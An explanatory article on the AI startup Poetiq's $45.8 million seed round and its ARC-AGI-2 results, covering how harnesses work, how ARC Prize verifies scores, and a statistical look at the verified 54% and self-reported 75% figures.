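# Poetiq's $45.8 million seed round and its ARC-AGI-2 record

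## What is Poetiq, and what did it announce in January 2026?

Poetiq is an artificial-intelligence company in Mountain View, California. It makes software that runs on top of other companies' large language models to improve their answers. Two former Google DeepMind researchers, Shumeet Baluja and Ian Fischer, founded it in June 2025. On 29 January 2026, Poetiq (2026) announced that it had raised $45.8 million in a seed round.

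Few people had heard of Poetiq before December 2025, when it took first place on ARC-AGI-2, a benchmark of coloured-grid puzzles that require inferring a rule from a few examples. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, tested Poetiq's software on unpublished puzzles and confirmed a score of 54% (ARC Prize, 2025). Poetiq outscored Google's own reasoning system, Gemini 3 Deep Think, while using a cheaper Google model, Gemini 3 Pro. Later that month, the company reported a score of 75% with OpenAI's GPT-5.2 on publicly available puzzles.

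Searches for Poetiq often turn up a different company. Poetic (2026), a San Francisco firm formerly called Forge, announced a $50 million Series A round (the stage of financing after seed) in June 2026. It sells software for automating business processes, so the two companies' descriptions sound similar, and transcripts of interviews with Fischer sometimes misspell Poetiq as "Poetic".

### Changing a model, and building around one

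A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that learns from large amounts of text and produces text or code in answer to a prompt. Its behaviour depends on its weights, which are billions of adjustable numbers. During training, the developer has the network predict the next piece of a text and measures the error. An algorithm called gradient descent then nudges every weight in the direction that shrinks the error:

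w ← w − η∇L(w)

Here w stands for the weights, L for the error, ∇L for the direction in which the error grows fastest, and η for the step size. After a very large number of steps, the developer stops and the weights stay fixed. Someone who types in a question gets the output of the network with those weights.

A company that wants a model to do better at the company's own work, such as reading insurance claims, can train it further. In fine-tuning, the company collects claims with the correct answers and runs more gradient steps on them. Reinforcement learning (RL) uses scores instead of correct answers. The LLM produces many attempts, a person or a program grades them, and the algorithm adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Both methods change the model's weights, and the company pays for a lot of computing.

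A harness is ordinary software around a base model (the LLM that it calls). It selects prompts for the model, checks the answers and sends further prompts, without changing the model's weights. For the insurance claims, a harness might have the model list the costs in a claim, add them up in a few lines of code and compare the sum with the total on the form. If the two differ, it sends the mismatch back to the model to check again. In an interview with Lightcone (2026), a podcast of the startup investor Y Combinator, Fischer described harnesses as code, prompts and data on top of one or more language models, and said that a company can in principle write one by hand, but that doing it well takes a lot of work.

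Fischer argues against fine-tuning mostly because of timing. A company spends heavily on fine-tuning this year's model, then a new model comes out that beats the fine-tuned one without any extra work, and the company has to pay again or fall behind. A company with a harness can reuse it with the new model. Fischer claimed that the harness needs no changes to benefit from the new model, though Poetiq can tune it again to gain more.

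Running a harness uses up some of the money saved on training, since it may call the model several times for a single problem. In the 2025 ARC-AGI-2 results, Poetiq used a harness, while NVARC, a team at NVIDIA, relied on training. NVARC did the heavy reasoning in advance, while preparing a large set of artificial puzzles. It trained small models on them, then trained further on the few examples in each test puzzle. ARC Prize reports that NVARC scored 24% at $0.20 a puzzle, while Poetiq scored 54% at about $30 a puzzle. The comparison is rough because NVARC worked under a contest's tight limits on computing time and on a different set of puzzles.

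A harness can also improve a given model only so much. ARC Prize judged that external loops of checking and revising meaningfully improve the commercial models of late 2025, but only where the base model already has enough knowledge of the subject. The harness also needs reliable feedback. An ARC puzzle comes with worked examples to test a guess against, and an insurance claim at least has a total to check, but plenty of office work provides neither.

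### The founders and the team

Baluja and Fischer are co-chief executives. Baluja was chief technology officer of Jamdat Mobile, a mobile-games company that went public in 2004, and then spent 21 years at Google, founding its mobile practice and starting a computer vision research group. Poetiq also credits Baluja with helping to originate YouTube's copyright system and contributing to more than 170 patents. In a career summary that Founder Lodge (2026) reproduces, Baluja reports starting work on neural networks in 1992.

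Fischer, whose background was in computer security and systems building, came to Google less directly. In 2015 Google bought Apportable, a company Fischer had co-founded with backing from Y Combinator, which made a tool for moving iPhone games to Android phones. Fischer told Lightcone about joining a new robotics team in Google's research division, deciding fairly quickly that "hardware is hard", and switching to machine learning for roughly the next decade. Poetiq's press release places Fischer's and Baluja's careers entirely at Google DeepMind, which is imprecise because Google DeepMind has existed only since April 2023, when Google merged DeepMind with its research group Google Brain. Most of Baluja's 21 years must therefore refer to Google more broadly.

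The idea for Poetiq seems to have grown out of work that Fischer did with colleagues just before leaving DeepMind. Fischer said their last paper there was about harnesses that the researchers wrote by hand around Gemini 1.5 Flash, one of Google's smaller models. On the hardest task, careful prompting alone brought the model to about 5%. Adding what Fischer calls reasoning strategies, which are coded procedures that control how the model works through a problem, raised that to 95%. Fischer quoted these figures in conversation and they come from the most extreme case, but Fischer also called the pattern typical. The pattern explains Poetiq's bet that most of the gain comes from the program around the prompts, and that software can learn to write that program in place of a research team.

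The team was very small for the field. One of the lead investors said it had six people in January 2026, and SiliconANGLE's *Poetiq nabs $45.8M in seed funding for its LLM-enhancing ‘meta-system’* (2026) reported that several of the others had also been researchers at Google. Fischer said there were seven research scientists and engineers in the Lightcone interview, released on 27 February as Y Combinator's *The Fastest Path To Super Intelligence* (2026).

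### The round

A seed round is usually a young company's first substantial sale of shares to outside investors, often before it has a finished product or much revenue. Investors have to judge the company mainly by its founders and whatever early evidence they can show.

FYRFLY Venture Partners and Surface Ventures co-led Poetiq's $45.8 million seed round, and Y Combinator, 468 Capital, Operator Collective, Hico Ventures and Neuron Venture Partners also invested. FYRFLY's law firm, Silicon Legal, lists the same amount and investors in *SLS Client FYRFLY Joins Poetiq’s $45.8MM Seed Round*.

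The amount is large for a seed round. Seltz, a startup building a search engine for AI programs, raised $12.5 million in seed funding in June 2026, according to Fortune's *Seltz, a startup rebuilding web search for AI agents, raises $12.5 million* (2026). Poetiq's round also looks large next to the usual investments of the two firms that led it. NFX, which keeps profiles of investors, lists FYRFLY's general partner Philipp Stauffer as investing $500,000 to $1.5 million at a time, from a current fund of $19.7 million. F4 Fund describes Surface Ventures as a $50 million fund for business software that writes cheques of $250,000 to $2 million. At the top of those ranges, the two leads would have supplied $3.5 million together, less than a tenth of the total. Profiles like these go out of date, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that the leads either invested far more than usual, perhaps with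 money raised for this deal, or left most of the sum to the other participants. Poetiq did not publish how much each investor contributed.

Poetiq did not disclose a valuation, the price that the investors and founders agreed for the whole company. Startup Intros (2026), a funding database, lists this as Poetiq's only round and leaves the valuation field blank. Bloomberg's *Former DeepMind Researchers Bet on Visual AI With New Startup* (2026) reports that Elorian, a comparable startup that also has a co-founder from Google DeepMind, announced $55 million in funding at a $300 million valuation in April 2026. At the same ratio of funding to valuation, Poetiq would be worth about $250 million, but the two deals are unrelated, so this is only an order-of-magnitude estimate.

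Poetiq gave the date it announced the round but not the date the round closed, so it is unclear whether the investors committed before or after the December benchmark results. Knowing the order would help show how much the results affected the price. Databases date the round a few days apart, probably because they logged the news on different days. Startups commonly announce a round weeks or months after signing it, and Poetiq worked without publicity until it released its ARC-AGI-2 results, so an earlier deal could have gone unannounced. The investors' published praise mentions the record, but they wrote it for the announcement and would have mentioned the record in any case. The size of the round is therefore not a reliable measure of how much investors valued the 54% score.

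### What Poetiq offers, and why its investors say they bought in

A client brings Poetiq a problem and a few hundred examples of it, whereas fine-tuning or RL would require thousands or millions. Poetiq's core software, an unpublished meta-system, then generates an agent that specialises in the problem and keeps improving the agent's accuracy and cost. An agent here means a harness together with the base model or models it calls, which can come from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or Meta, or be the client's own.

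According to SiliconANGLE, a Poetiq agent generates a possible answer to a task, collects feedback on it, and has the LLM use that feedback to improve it. For complex requests, the agent works through a sequence of questions first. It stops once it has enough information, which Poetiq expects will save its clients money. Clients can instead bring an agent they already have. Fischer said that Poetiq could then optimise the whole agent or only a part of it, such as the prompts or the reasoning strategies.

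In February 2026, Fischer told Lightcone that Poetiq had not released anything yet, and invited businesses with hard problems to sign up for early access. Haley Brannan wrote in *Poetiq*, a profile for the website of the investor Operator Collective, that the company was hiring people to make the meta-system easier for large companies to use. Some of what Poetiq promised in the press release therefore had no public evidence at the time, in particular the claim that its agents get faster and more accurate with each related problem they solve.

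Poetiq's investors gave their reasons in public, though they had every motive to praise a company they had just funded. Stauffer of FYRFLY called it "remarkable" that six people had topped the benchmark within six months of launching. Gyan Kapur of Surface Ventures liked that Poetiq "doesn't need to outcompete frontier models or pick sides" because it can work with any of them. Brannan's argument was about cost. Reinforcement learning takes weeks and huge numbers of examples, which only the largest companies can afford, and generating the examples artificially is often impractical outside mathematics and programming. If a few hundred real examples were enough, many more businesses could afford a specialised system.

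Kapur's point is the most open to dispute. Poetiq may not want to compete with the model makers, but they can compete with Poetiq by building the same kind of checking and revising into their own products. ARC Prize expected this to happen eventually with general-purpose harness improvements. But it also expected the highest accuracy on particular tasks to keep depending on specialised knowledge and checks added from outside, which leaves room for a company like Poetiq.

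### The MIT study in the press release

To show that businesses need such a product, Poetiq cited "an MIT study of 300 public AI implementations". According to the study, companies had invested $30 to $40 billion in generative AI (systems, including LLMs, that produce text, images or code), yet 95% of organisations were "getting zero return". Poetiq argued that the projects that had not paid off were ideal candidates for its software, because the software can improve any LLM's reasoning.

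The study is MIT NANDA's *The GenAI Divide*. Aditya Challapally, Chris Pease, Ramesh Raskar and Pradyumna Chari wrote it, and it dates from July 2025, according to the University of Rochester's research list *AI Use in the Workplace*. In addition to the 300 public projects, the study drew on interviews with representatives of 52 organisations and a survey of 153 senior leaders at four industry conferences, according to PPC Land's *MIT reveals 95% of GenAI initiatives fail as learning gap widens*.

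The 95% figure is much less certain than it looks in a press release. MIT NANDA counted a specialised AI tool as a success only if users or executives had reported a marked and sustained effect on productivity or profit. It counted modest or unmeasured gains as no return. The researchers called the figures "directionally accurate", said they were based on individual interviews rather than official company reporting, and warned that organisations may define success differently.

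The 95% also includes organisations that never ran a pilot. MIT NANDA reported that 60% of organisations had evaluated a specialised tool, whether built in-house or bought, 20% had piloted one and 5% had put one into production. A quarter of those that ran a pilot therefore went on to real use, which is a poor rate but much higher than 5%. General-purpose chatbots did far better, with about 83% of pilots leading to adoption. Fortune (2025) noted the same contrast, reporting that formal projects were showing no effect on profit and loss while workers at more than 90% of the companies were using personal chatbot accounts for their jobs, often without approval.

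The study's diagnosis is a harder problem for Poetiq's argument, because Poetiq sells better reasoning and MIT NANDA concluded that model quality did not seem to separate the successes from the failures. It blamed tools that do not retain feedback, do not adapt to their setting and fit badly into the way people work. One lawyer in the study had a $50,000 contract-analysis tool from a vendor that claimed to use the same underlying technology as ChatGPT, but still went back to ChatGPT for drafting because the results were better. In that case the software around the model had made the results worse. A harness is a wrapper, and a chief information officer who had sat through dozens of demonstrations dismissed most of the products as "wrappers or science projects".

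Other MIT NANDA findings are more favourable to Poetiq. Executives and users ranked concerns about model quality as the second most common obstacle to projects, behind reluctance to adopt new tools, although MIT NANDA attributed those concerns to people finding company systems less reliable than the chatbots they used privately. Partnerships with outside firms succeeded twice as often as in-house projects. Successful buyers wanted tools that were customised to a particular process and would improve over time, which is close to what Poetiq promises. But they judged tools by business results rather than software benchmarks, and in January 2026 Poetiq's main evidence was a benchmark result.

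## What does ARC-AGI-2 test, and how does a score become official?

An ARC-AGI-2 puzzle contains a few example pairs of grids, typically three. Each pair consists of an input and the output that an unstated rule produces from it. The test-taker has to apply the same rule to a new input and construct the missing output. Grids range from one cell to 30 rows by 30 columns, and every cell holds a digit from 0 to 9, which people usually see as a colour.

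ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-1 & ARC-AGI-2 Guide* includes a tiny puzzle in this format:

```
Example 1        Example 2        Example 3        Test

1 0     1 1      0 0     4 4      0 0     6 6      0 0     ? ?
0 0  →  1 1      4 0  →  4 4      6 0  →  6 6      0 8  →  ? ?
```

In the first example, a grid with a single 1 becomes a grid full of 1s. A good guess is that the one digit other than 0 fills the grid, wherever it is. This rule fits all three examples, and it turns the test input into four 8s, which is the correct answer. A rule that the digit in the top-left corner fills the grid would fit the first example but not the second, where the corner holds a 0 and the output is all 4s.

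A rule can fit every example and still be wrong. In all three example inputs, the non-zero digit is in the left column, so "fill the grid with the non-zero digit from the left column" fits them too. That rule gives no answer for the test input, where the left column holds only 0s. A harness can automatically test a guess against the examples, which catches many wrong rules but not all of them.

Real ARC-AGI-2 puzzles are much harder. One has a key made of coloured rectangles with different numbers of holes, and the test-taker has to give every other shape the colour of the rectangle with the same number of holes. In another, the test-taker has to stack shapes at one side of the grid, and the colour of their outlines determines which side. An answer counts only if the grid has the right size and every cell is correct.

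### The idea behind the series

François Chollet created the first version of the benchmark in 2019, while working at Google. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he argued that AI researchers learned little about intelligence by measuring skill at particular tasks such as chess. A program can be good at chess because its programmers built in a lot of knowledge or because it practiced an enormous amount, and neither means that it could cope with something new. Chollet defined intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills. If two systems start with the same knowledge and get the same amount of practice at unfamiliar tasks, the one that becomes more skilled is more intelligent.

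The puzzles are meant to measure this. Each has its own rule, so memorising old puzzles should not help much, and solvers get only a handful of examples to learn from. The puzzles are designed to require only what developmental psychologists call Core Knowledge, the basic ideas about objects, goals, small numbers and geometry that people have from early childhood. Chollet also required that developers not know the test puzzles in advance, because they could otherwise write the solutions into their programs.

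A harness built for grid puzzles does not fit this scheme very well. Chollet wrote that the test should not be used on systems with more built-in knowledge than it assumes. A specialised harness contains some of its developers' knowledge of how to approach such puzzles, and the LLM inside it was trained on far more text than any person could read. A high score is good evidence that the combined system can solve unfamiliar grid puzzles, but weaker evidence that it is intelligent in Chollet's sense.

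### What ARC-AGI-2 made harder

The original benchmark, now called ARC-AGI-1, remained difficult for AI systems for about five years. The winning entry in a 2020 contest scored 20%, and the best score was only about 34% in early 2024, although LLMs had grown more than 10,000-fold over that period. In late 2024, a preview of OpenAI's o3, a model that reasons at length before answering, scored 76% at an estimated $200 a puzzle and 88% at an estimated $20,000.

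By then the benchmark's weaknesses were clear. *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025) reported that entries in the 2020 contest had together solved 49% of the hidden puzzles, mostly by brute force, trying huge numbers of small programs until one fit the examples. According to *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of the field, most of the puzzles took only one or two steps of reasoning. The organisers had also used the same 100 hidden puzzles in four contests and given entrants roughly 10,000 scores on them, so entrants could gradually tune their programs to those puzzles.

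ARC-AGI-2 came out on 24 March 2025. Its makers dropped the evaluation puzzles that the 2020 entries had solved and designed new ones with larger grids, more objects and several rules that interact. Some puzzles require a sequence of steps, each of which depends on the result of the one before.

In the makers' tests, people took an average of 2.7 minutes to complete an ARC-AGI-2 puzzle. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a paper on the next benchmark in the series, puts the average at about five minutes, compared with 30 seconds for ARC-AGI-1. Models at the time scored far lower on ARC-AGI-2 than on ARC-AGI-1. The public version of o3, at its medium setting, dropped from 53% to 3%, and Chollet and colleagues treat anything under 5% as noise.

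### The puzzle sets and the two attempts

ARC-AGI-2 has one set of puzzles for training and three for evaluation, two of which are hidden. Chollet and colleagues give the sizes of the hidden sets, and ARC Prize (2025) listed all four sets at the launch.

| Set | Puzzles | Who can see them | Main use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public training | 1,000 | Anyone | Learning the format, training models |
| Public evaluation | 120 | Anyone | Developers' own tests |
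| Semi-private evaluation | 120 | ARC Prize, and outside companies whose models it tests | Verified scores, live contest ranking |
| Private evaluation | 120 | A few trusted parties | Final contest ranking |

The semi-private set is only semi-private because ARC Prize has to send the puzzles to Google's or OpenAI's computers to test Gemini or GPT. ARC Prize requires the companies to agree not to keep the data, but acknowledges that some puzzles may leak over time. It uses the private set only for programs that run without an internet connection.

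The makers matched the three evaluation sets for difficulty, so that people's average success rates on them differ by at most one percentage point. A system should score about the same on all three. If it scores much higher on the public set, its developers may have tuned it to those puzzles, or the base model may have been trained on them. Poetiq's verified 54% is therefore stronger evidence than the 75% it reported on public puzzles.

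Test-takers, whether people or AI systems, can submit two answers for each test input and get credit if either is correct. In 2019, Chollet allowed three. ARC Prize says some puzzles are deliberately ambiguous and need a second guess, which also protects against ambiguities the designers missed.

### The human baseline

The 100% human score that ARC Prize lists for ARC-AGI-2 means that each puzzle was solved by at least two people, not that any one person solved them all.

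The 100% figure comes from tests with 407 members of the public between November 2024 and May 2025. They worked alone at computers in a conference room for 90 minutes and received $115 to $150 for taking part, plus $5 for each puzzle they solved. About nine or ten people tried each candidate puzzle. ARC Prize kept a puzzle only if at least two of them had solved one or more of its test inputs within two attempts. The figure is therefore a result of how ARC Prize chose the puzzles.

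The average person did much worse. ARC Prize put the average at 60% in its launch results. Other averages differ, probably because they cover different puzzles or count attempts differently. Chollet and colleagues report that people solved 66% of the test inputs they attempted, or 75% when the results are averaged by puzzle. *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)*, a post on the forum LessWrong, estimates from a chart in the ARC-AGI-2 paper that about 4.8 people solved the average semi-private puzzle, which works out at 53% or less. Poetiq's 54% was therefore slightly below ARC Prize's figure for the average person and about level with the forum post's.

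The post also questions how well these averages reflect what people can do. Participants had a fixed time and earned money for each solution, so the best strategy was to abandon a hard puzzle and move on. Someone with more time might have solved it. The selection rule could also let through puzzles that hardly anyone can solve. Suppose only one person in nine can solve a certain puzzle, and nine people try it. The chance that two or more succeed is

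1 − (8/9)⁹ − 9 × (1/9) × (8/9)⁸ ≈ 0.26

About a quarter of such puzzles would pass. An AI system can therefore score far above the average person while solving only puzzles that some people can solve.

### How ARC Prize verifies a score

The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that Chollet and Mike Knoop founded in 2024, announced on 4 November 2025 that it would recognise only scores it had measured itself on hidden puzzles. It said companies' own figures are hard to compare because they often rest on different puzzles and prompts. It also listed startup fundraising among the reasons people publicise their scores. Poetiq announced its preliminary results 16 days later, according to TechTalks' *Beyond raw intelligence* (2025).

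ARC Prize mostly tests models from large companies. Its policy as of November 2026, which may differ in detail from the rules Poetiq faced, requires a commercial model to bring in more than $10 million a month. ARC Prize reasons that a company with enough customers to earn that much has to make its model useful for many things and cannot simply tune it to one benchmark. A small developer can get a verified score only if ARC Prize selects its work as exceptional and the developer publishes the full code.

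The developer submits a notebook, a document of runnable code, on the contest website Kaggle. ARC Prize checks the code for anything that might record the puzzles or send them to an unknown service. It then replaces the public puzzles with the semi-private ones and runs the notebook using its own accounts with the model companies. The run must finish within 12 hours and cost no more than $10,000, or about $83 a puzzle. ARC Prize links to Poetiq's submission as an example for others.

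ARC Prize uses the result of a single run, and each of the 120 puzzles is worth about 0.8 percentage points. The policy also requires the public and semi-private scores to be within three points of each other. That is strict for sets of this size. If a system solves about half of all such puzzles, the difference between its scores on two random sets of 120 has a standard deviation of

√(0.5 × 0.5/120 + 0.5 × 0.5/120) ≈ 0.065

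or 6.5 points. Matching the sets for difficulty should reduce this somewhat, but a system whose developers had never looked at the public puzzles could still miss the three-point limit by chance.

When ARC Prize tests an ordinary model, it gives the model a puzzle and gets back a grid, without a harness or any way to run code. Poetiq's entry used a harness, so it belonged in a different category. On 5 December 2025, ARC Prize announced a new leaderboard category for harnesses, "Model Refinements", together with Poetiq's verified result. The leaderboard now shows what a base model scores alone and what it scores inside a harness.

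The leaderboard shows the cost per task alongside each score, because brute force could eventually solve the puzzles with unlimited money. ARC Prize calculates the cost from the models' retail prices. It does not limit what a company spends on training a model, and the cost per task does not directly include that spending. The figure can help someone decide whether to run a system, but it does not measure efficiency as Chollet defined it, which depends on how much knowledge and practice the system needed.

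AI companies help fund the foundation. ARC Prize says donors have no influence on its tests and no special access to the hidden puzzles, and an outside panel of academics reviews its methods.

### The Kaggle contest

ARC Prize also runs a contest on Kaggle, with much tighter limits. The 2025 contest lasted from 26 March to 3 November and drew 15,154 entries from 1,455 teams. Each program had 12 hours on four NVIDIA L4 graphics chips, about $50 worth of computing, to solve the 240 puzzles in the semi-private and private sets. The programs had no internet access, so they could not call commercial models such as Gemini or GPT, which ruled out a harness like Poetiq's.

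During the contest, teams saw their scores on the semi-private set. The final ranking depended on the private set, and teams had to publish their code before seeing their scores on it. NVARC, the NVIDIA team, won with 24.03% at $0.20 a puzzle. The ARChitects came second with 16.53%, and MindsAI third with 12.64%. The contest's $50 limit for 240 puzzles allowed about $0.21 each, which largely explains NVARC's low cost.

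Nobody won the $700,000 grand prize, which required a score of at least 85% within those limits. In *ARC Prize 2025*, Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) judged that reaching 85% had become mainly an engineering problem, but that doing so cheaply still required new scientific ideas. According to its *ARC-AGI-2 Competition*, ARC Prize kept the 85% target for its 2026 contest, with a $150,000 bonus for the first eligible team to reach it.

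## What did Poetiq score, and at what cost?

Poetiq's one verified score on ARC-AGI-2 is 54%, at $30.57 a puzzle, with Gemini 3 Pro as the base model. The company also published its own results on the public puzzles in November and late December 2025. The December score of 75% is its highest, but there is no sign that ARC Prize verified it.

| Date (2025) | Puzzles | Base model | Score | Cost per task | Who ran the test |
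|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 November | Public evaluation set | Gemini 3 and GPT-5.1 | About 61% at best | Varied by version | Poetiq |
| 5 December | Semi-private evaluation set | Gemini 3 Pro | 54% | $30.57 | ARC Prize |
| Late December | Public evaluation set | GPT-5.2 X-High | 75% | Under $8 | Poetiq |

### The November results

Poetiq's November release covered several versions of its system, built on Gemini 3, OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and open models. According to The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* (2025), Poetiq claimed to have roughly reached the ceiling on ARC-AGI-1 and to have passed the average human score of 60% on ARC-AGI-2. Aigazine, a less reliable source, reports an ARC-AGI-2 score of 61%.

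Poetiq pointed out that many LLMs do much worse on ARC-AGI-1's semi-private puzzles than on its public ones, and it expected its own scores to fall too. It hoped for a smaller drop on ARC-AGI-2, whose makers matched the sets more carefully. Poetiq also said it had never trained its system on ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, but it could not promise the same for the base models.

When ARC Prize tested Gemini 3 Deep Think, its prompts gave the model grids of numbers and did not mention ARC or any colours. In its reasoning, the model still called 3 green and 6 magenta, the colours ARC uses for those numbers. ARC Prize took this as strong evidence that Gemini 3 had been trained on a lot of ARC data, though it could not tell how much that helped.

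Poetiq's software scored 54% when ARC Prize ran it on the semi-private puzzles, seven points below the reported 61%. The drop could be due to familiarity with the public puzzles or to chance, which alone produces differences of around six points between two separate sets of 120 puzzles. The two scores may also come from different versions of the software, since Aigazine describes one that combines Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1, while ARC Prize tested one built on Gemini 3 Pro.

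Poetiq says in the notes to its published code that anyone can use it to recreate the Gemini 3 results on the public puzzles. Only ARC Prize can repeat the official test.

### The verified result next to its rivals

In early December 2025, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had the top verified score for a commercial model at an ordinary price, 37.6%. Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, which uses far more computing on each problem, had reached 45%. TechTalks puts Deep Think's cost at $77.16 a puzzle, compared with $30.57 for Poetiq. ARC Prize rounds Poetiq's cost to $30 in one place and $31 in another.

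The last two columns of this table follow from the scores and costs.

| System | Score | Cost per task | Cost per solved puzzle | Cost of all 120 puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro alone | 31% | $0.81 | $2.61 | $97 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 alone | 37.6% | $2.20 | $5.85 | $264 |
| Poetiq with Gemini 3 Pro | 54% | $30.57 | $56.61 | $3,668 |
| Gemini 3 Deep Think | 45% | $77.16 | $171.47 | $9,259 |

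In its funding announcement, Poetiq said it had beaten Deep Think "at half the cost per task". Its software cost a little less than that, at $30.57 per task, or about 40% of Deep Think's $77.16. But Deep Think was the most expensive system in the comparison. Poetiq's software cost about 14 times as much per task as Claude Opus 4.5, and about 38 times as much as Gemini 3 Pro, the model it was built on.

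Cost per task counts failures as well as successes, so a system can look cheap because it gives up early. Dividing by the share of puzzles solved corrects for this:

cost per solved puzzle = cost per task ÷ share solved

Poetiq spent $30.57 per puzzle and solved 54% of them, which works out to $56.61 per puzzle solved. By this measure its cost advantage over Deep Think is larger, because it also solved more puzzles. It cost about 22 times as much as Gemini 3 Pro per puzzle solved, compared with 38 times as much per puzzle attempted.

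For someone who already has Gemini 3 Pro, the more useful number is the price of each additional success. Adding Poetiq's software raises the cost by $29.76 a puzzle and the share solved by 23 percentage points:

($30.57 − $0.81) ÷ (0.54 − 0.31) ≈ $129

Each extra solved puzzle therefore cost about $129. The same sum for moving from Gemini 3 Pro to Deep Think gives about $545.

Whether $129 is a good price depends on what a solution is worth. Suppose a company has 1,000 such problems and earns $100 for each one solved. With Gemini 3 Pro alone, it would solve 310 and keep about $30,200 after paying for the model. With Poetiq's software, it would solve 540 but keep only about $23,400. At $200 a solution, it would keep more with Poetiq, about $77,400 compared with $61,200 for the base model. These figures leave out the harm done by wrong answers, which could make the more accurate system worth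 buying at a lower price per solution.

Deep Think's cost may also be less exact than it looks. A note on ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* describes some costs as provisional estimates, based on Gemini 3 Pro's prices, for a model that has yet to be released and retested. The note probably refers to Deep Think, which ARC Prize tested as a preview. If so, ARC Prize priced both systems at the same rates, and Poetiq cost less because it had the model generate less text. Customers could not infer from that comparison what Google would eventually charge.

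Deep Think used 138,000 tokens (the word fragments by which companies bill for LLMs) to reason about one ARC-AGI-1 puzzle, while Gemini 3 Pro solved the same puzzle with 96 tokens. Google had already found a way to raise accuracy by spending much more on a puzzle, but Poetiq gained more accuracy for each extra dollar.

Poetiq also tried the same software with Claude Opus 4.5. It reported accuracy close to the Gemini version's, at about $60 a puzzle. That is roughly twice the cost of the Gemini version and 27 times the cost of Opus 4.5 alone. ARC Prize repeated these figures but attributed them to Poetiq.

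### Could the lead over Deep Think be luck?

Poetiq led Deep Think by nine percentage points, or about 11 puzzles out of 120. A different selection of puzzles, equally hard on average, might have suited one system better than the other. The usual way to estimate this effect is to treat the 120 puzzles as a random sample from a much larger collection. The standard error, which is the typical distance between a score on the sample and the score on the whole collection, is then

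Poetiq: √(0.54 × 0.46 ÷ 120) ≈ 0.045

Deep Think: √(0.45 × 0.55 ÷ 120) ≈ 0.045

Each score is therefore uncertain by about 4.5 points. If the two results were independent, the standard error of the gap would be

√(0.045² + 0.045²) ≈ 0.064

or 6.4 points. The nine-point lead is only about 1.4 times that. Two equally good systems would end up at least nine points apart, in one direction or the other, about 16% of the time. Most researchers would not call that a clear win.

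The 23-point gain over Gemini 3 Pro on its own is much more certain. It is about 3.7 times its standard error, so luck with the puzzles is very unlikely to explain it.

The 16% figure is probably too pessimistic about Poetiq, because both systems faced the same puzzles. Both solve the easy ones and fail the very hard ones, so those puzzles don't help show which system is better. A puzzle-by-puzzle comparison would count only the puzzles that one system solved and the other did not. If the systems were equally good, each would be equally likely to be the one that solved any such puzzle.

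The totals fix the difference at about 11 puzzles but leave open how many puzzles separated the systems. Here are three possibilities:

| Solved only by Poetiq | Solved only by Deep Think | Chance of so large a gap between equal systems |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0 | 0.1% |
| 16 | 5 | 3% |
| 26 | 15 | 12% |

Poetiq's lead over Deep Think is solid if Deep Think solved almost nothing that Poetiq missed, but much weaker if each system solved many puzzles that the other could not. In the second case, a customer might do best by using both. Someone with the puzzle-by-puzzle results could check which is true in a few minutes.

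Poetiq's score also depends partly on luck, because an LLM can answer the same question differently each time and ARC Prize relies on a single run. More puzzles would not remove this source of luck. Repeating the test several times would show how much the score varies on the same 120 puzzles.

None of this weakens the cost comparison much. Even if the two systems were equally accurate, Poetiq's would still have cost only 40% as much as Deep Think, though Deep Think's price is uncertain.

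### The 75% with GPT-5.2

OpenAI released GPT-5.2 within days of the verified result, and Poetiq soon began using it. With the model's X-High setting, which allows the longest reasoning, Poetiq reported 75% on the public evaluation set at under $8 a puzzle. That is less than $10.67 per solved puzzle, under a fifth of what each solved puzzle cost in the verified run.

Poetiq said that X-High, the setting with the most reasoning, probably costs less per puzzle than High, the next setting down, because it reaches correct answers sooner. Every failed attempt in a harness adds to the cost, so a model that costs more per attempt can still be cheaper per puzzle if it needs fewer attempts.

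Poetiq said it had not trained GPT-5.2 or tuned its system to that model. According to The Decoder, however, the result required changes to the prompt and to the code that controls how the system reasons. Poetiq planned to release the new code soon. In its published notes, Poetiq promises only that people can recreate the Gemini 3 results.

*2025-12-25 Daily Ai News* (Dan, 2025) described ARC Prize's verification as pending. The post is a news roundup and not a strong source, but later documents are consistent with it. In their January 2026 report on the year's results, Chollet and colleagues describe verifying Poetiq's Gemini 3 Pro version and do not mention a run with GPT-5.2. Ten days later, Poetiq still described the 75% as a public-set score in its funding announcement, where it would surely have mentioned an official score that high if it had one.

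ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*, a separate list for outside developers' work, has entries up to late July 2026 but does not show a GPT-5.2 result from Poetiq either. This is weak evidence that the result was unverified, because the list also leaves out Poetiq's verified 54%. Overall, the evidence suggests that the 75% was still unverified in January 2026 and probably remained so.

Cost was probably not the obstacle. At under $8 a puzzle, a run on 120 puzzles would have cost less than $960, about a quarter of the Gemini run's cost. No source gives the reason, but ARC Prize requires developers to publish their full code, which may have mattered if Poetiq had not finished releasing it.

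If the GPT-5.2 version lost the same seven points between the public and semi-private puzzles as the Gemini figures suggest, its missing semi-private score would have been about 68%, still a large improvement on 54%. This is a rough guess, because it relies on a single earlier drop and different base models may have learned the public puzzles to different degrees.

### What was the 16-point gain measured against?

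In its funding announcement, Poetiq called the 75% "a 16 percentage point improvement on the previous SOTA" (state of the art, or best result). Two sentences earlier, it described its record on the semi-private set with Gemini 3 Pro but didn't give the score, which was 54%. Compared with that record, the gain would be 21 points.

A 16-point gain to 75% implies a previous best of 59%. The Decoder reported a gain of roughly 15 points, which implies about 60%, and identified Poetiq's own November results as the previous best. If Aigazine's figure of 61% is right, the gain was 14 points. These small differences probably come from rounding or from comparing against different earlier versions of Poetiq's system.

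Poetiq most likely compared two of its own public-set scores, then. That is a fair comparison, and fairer than subtracting 54 from 75. But the 16 points would then be an improvement on Poetiq's own unofficial result, while the announcement presents them as the next step after an official record.

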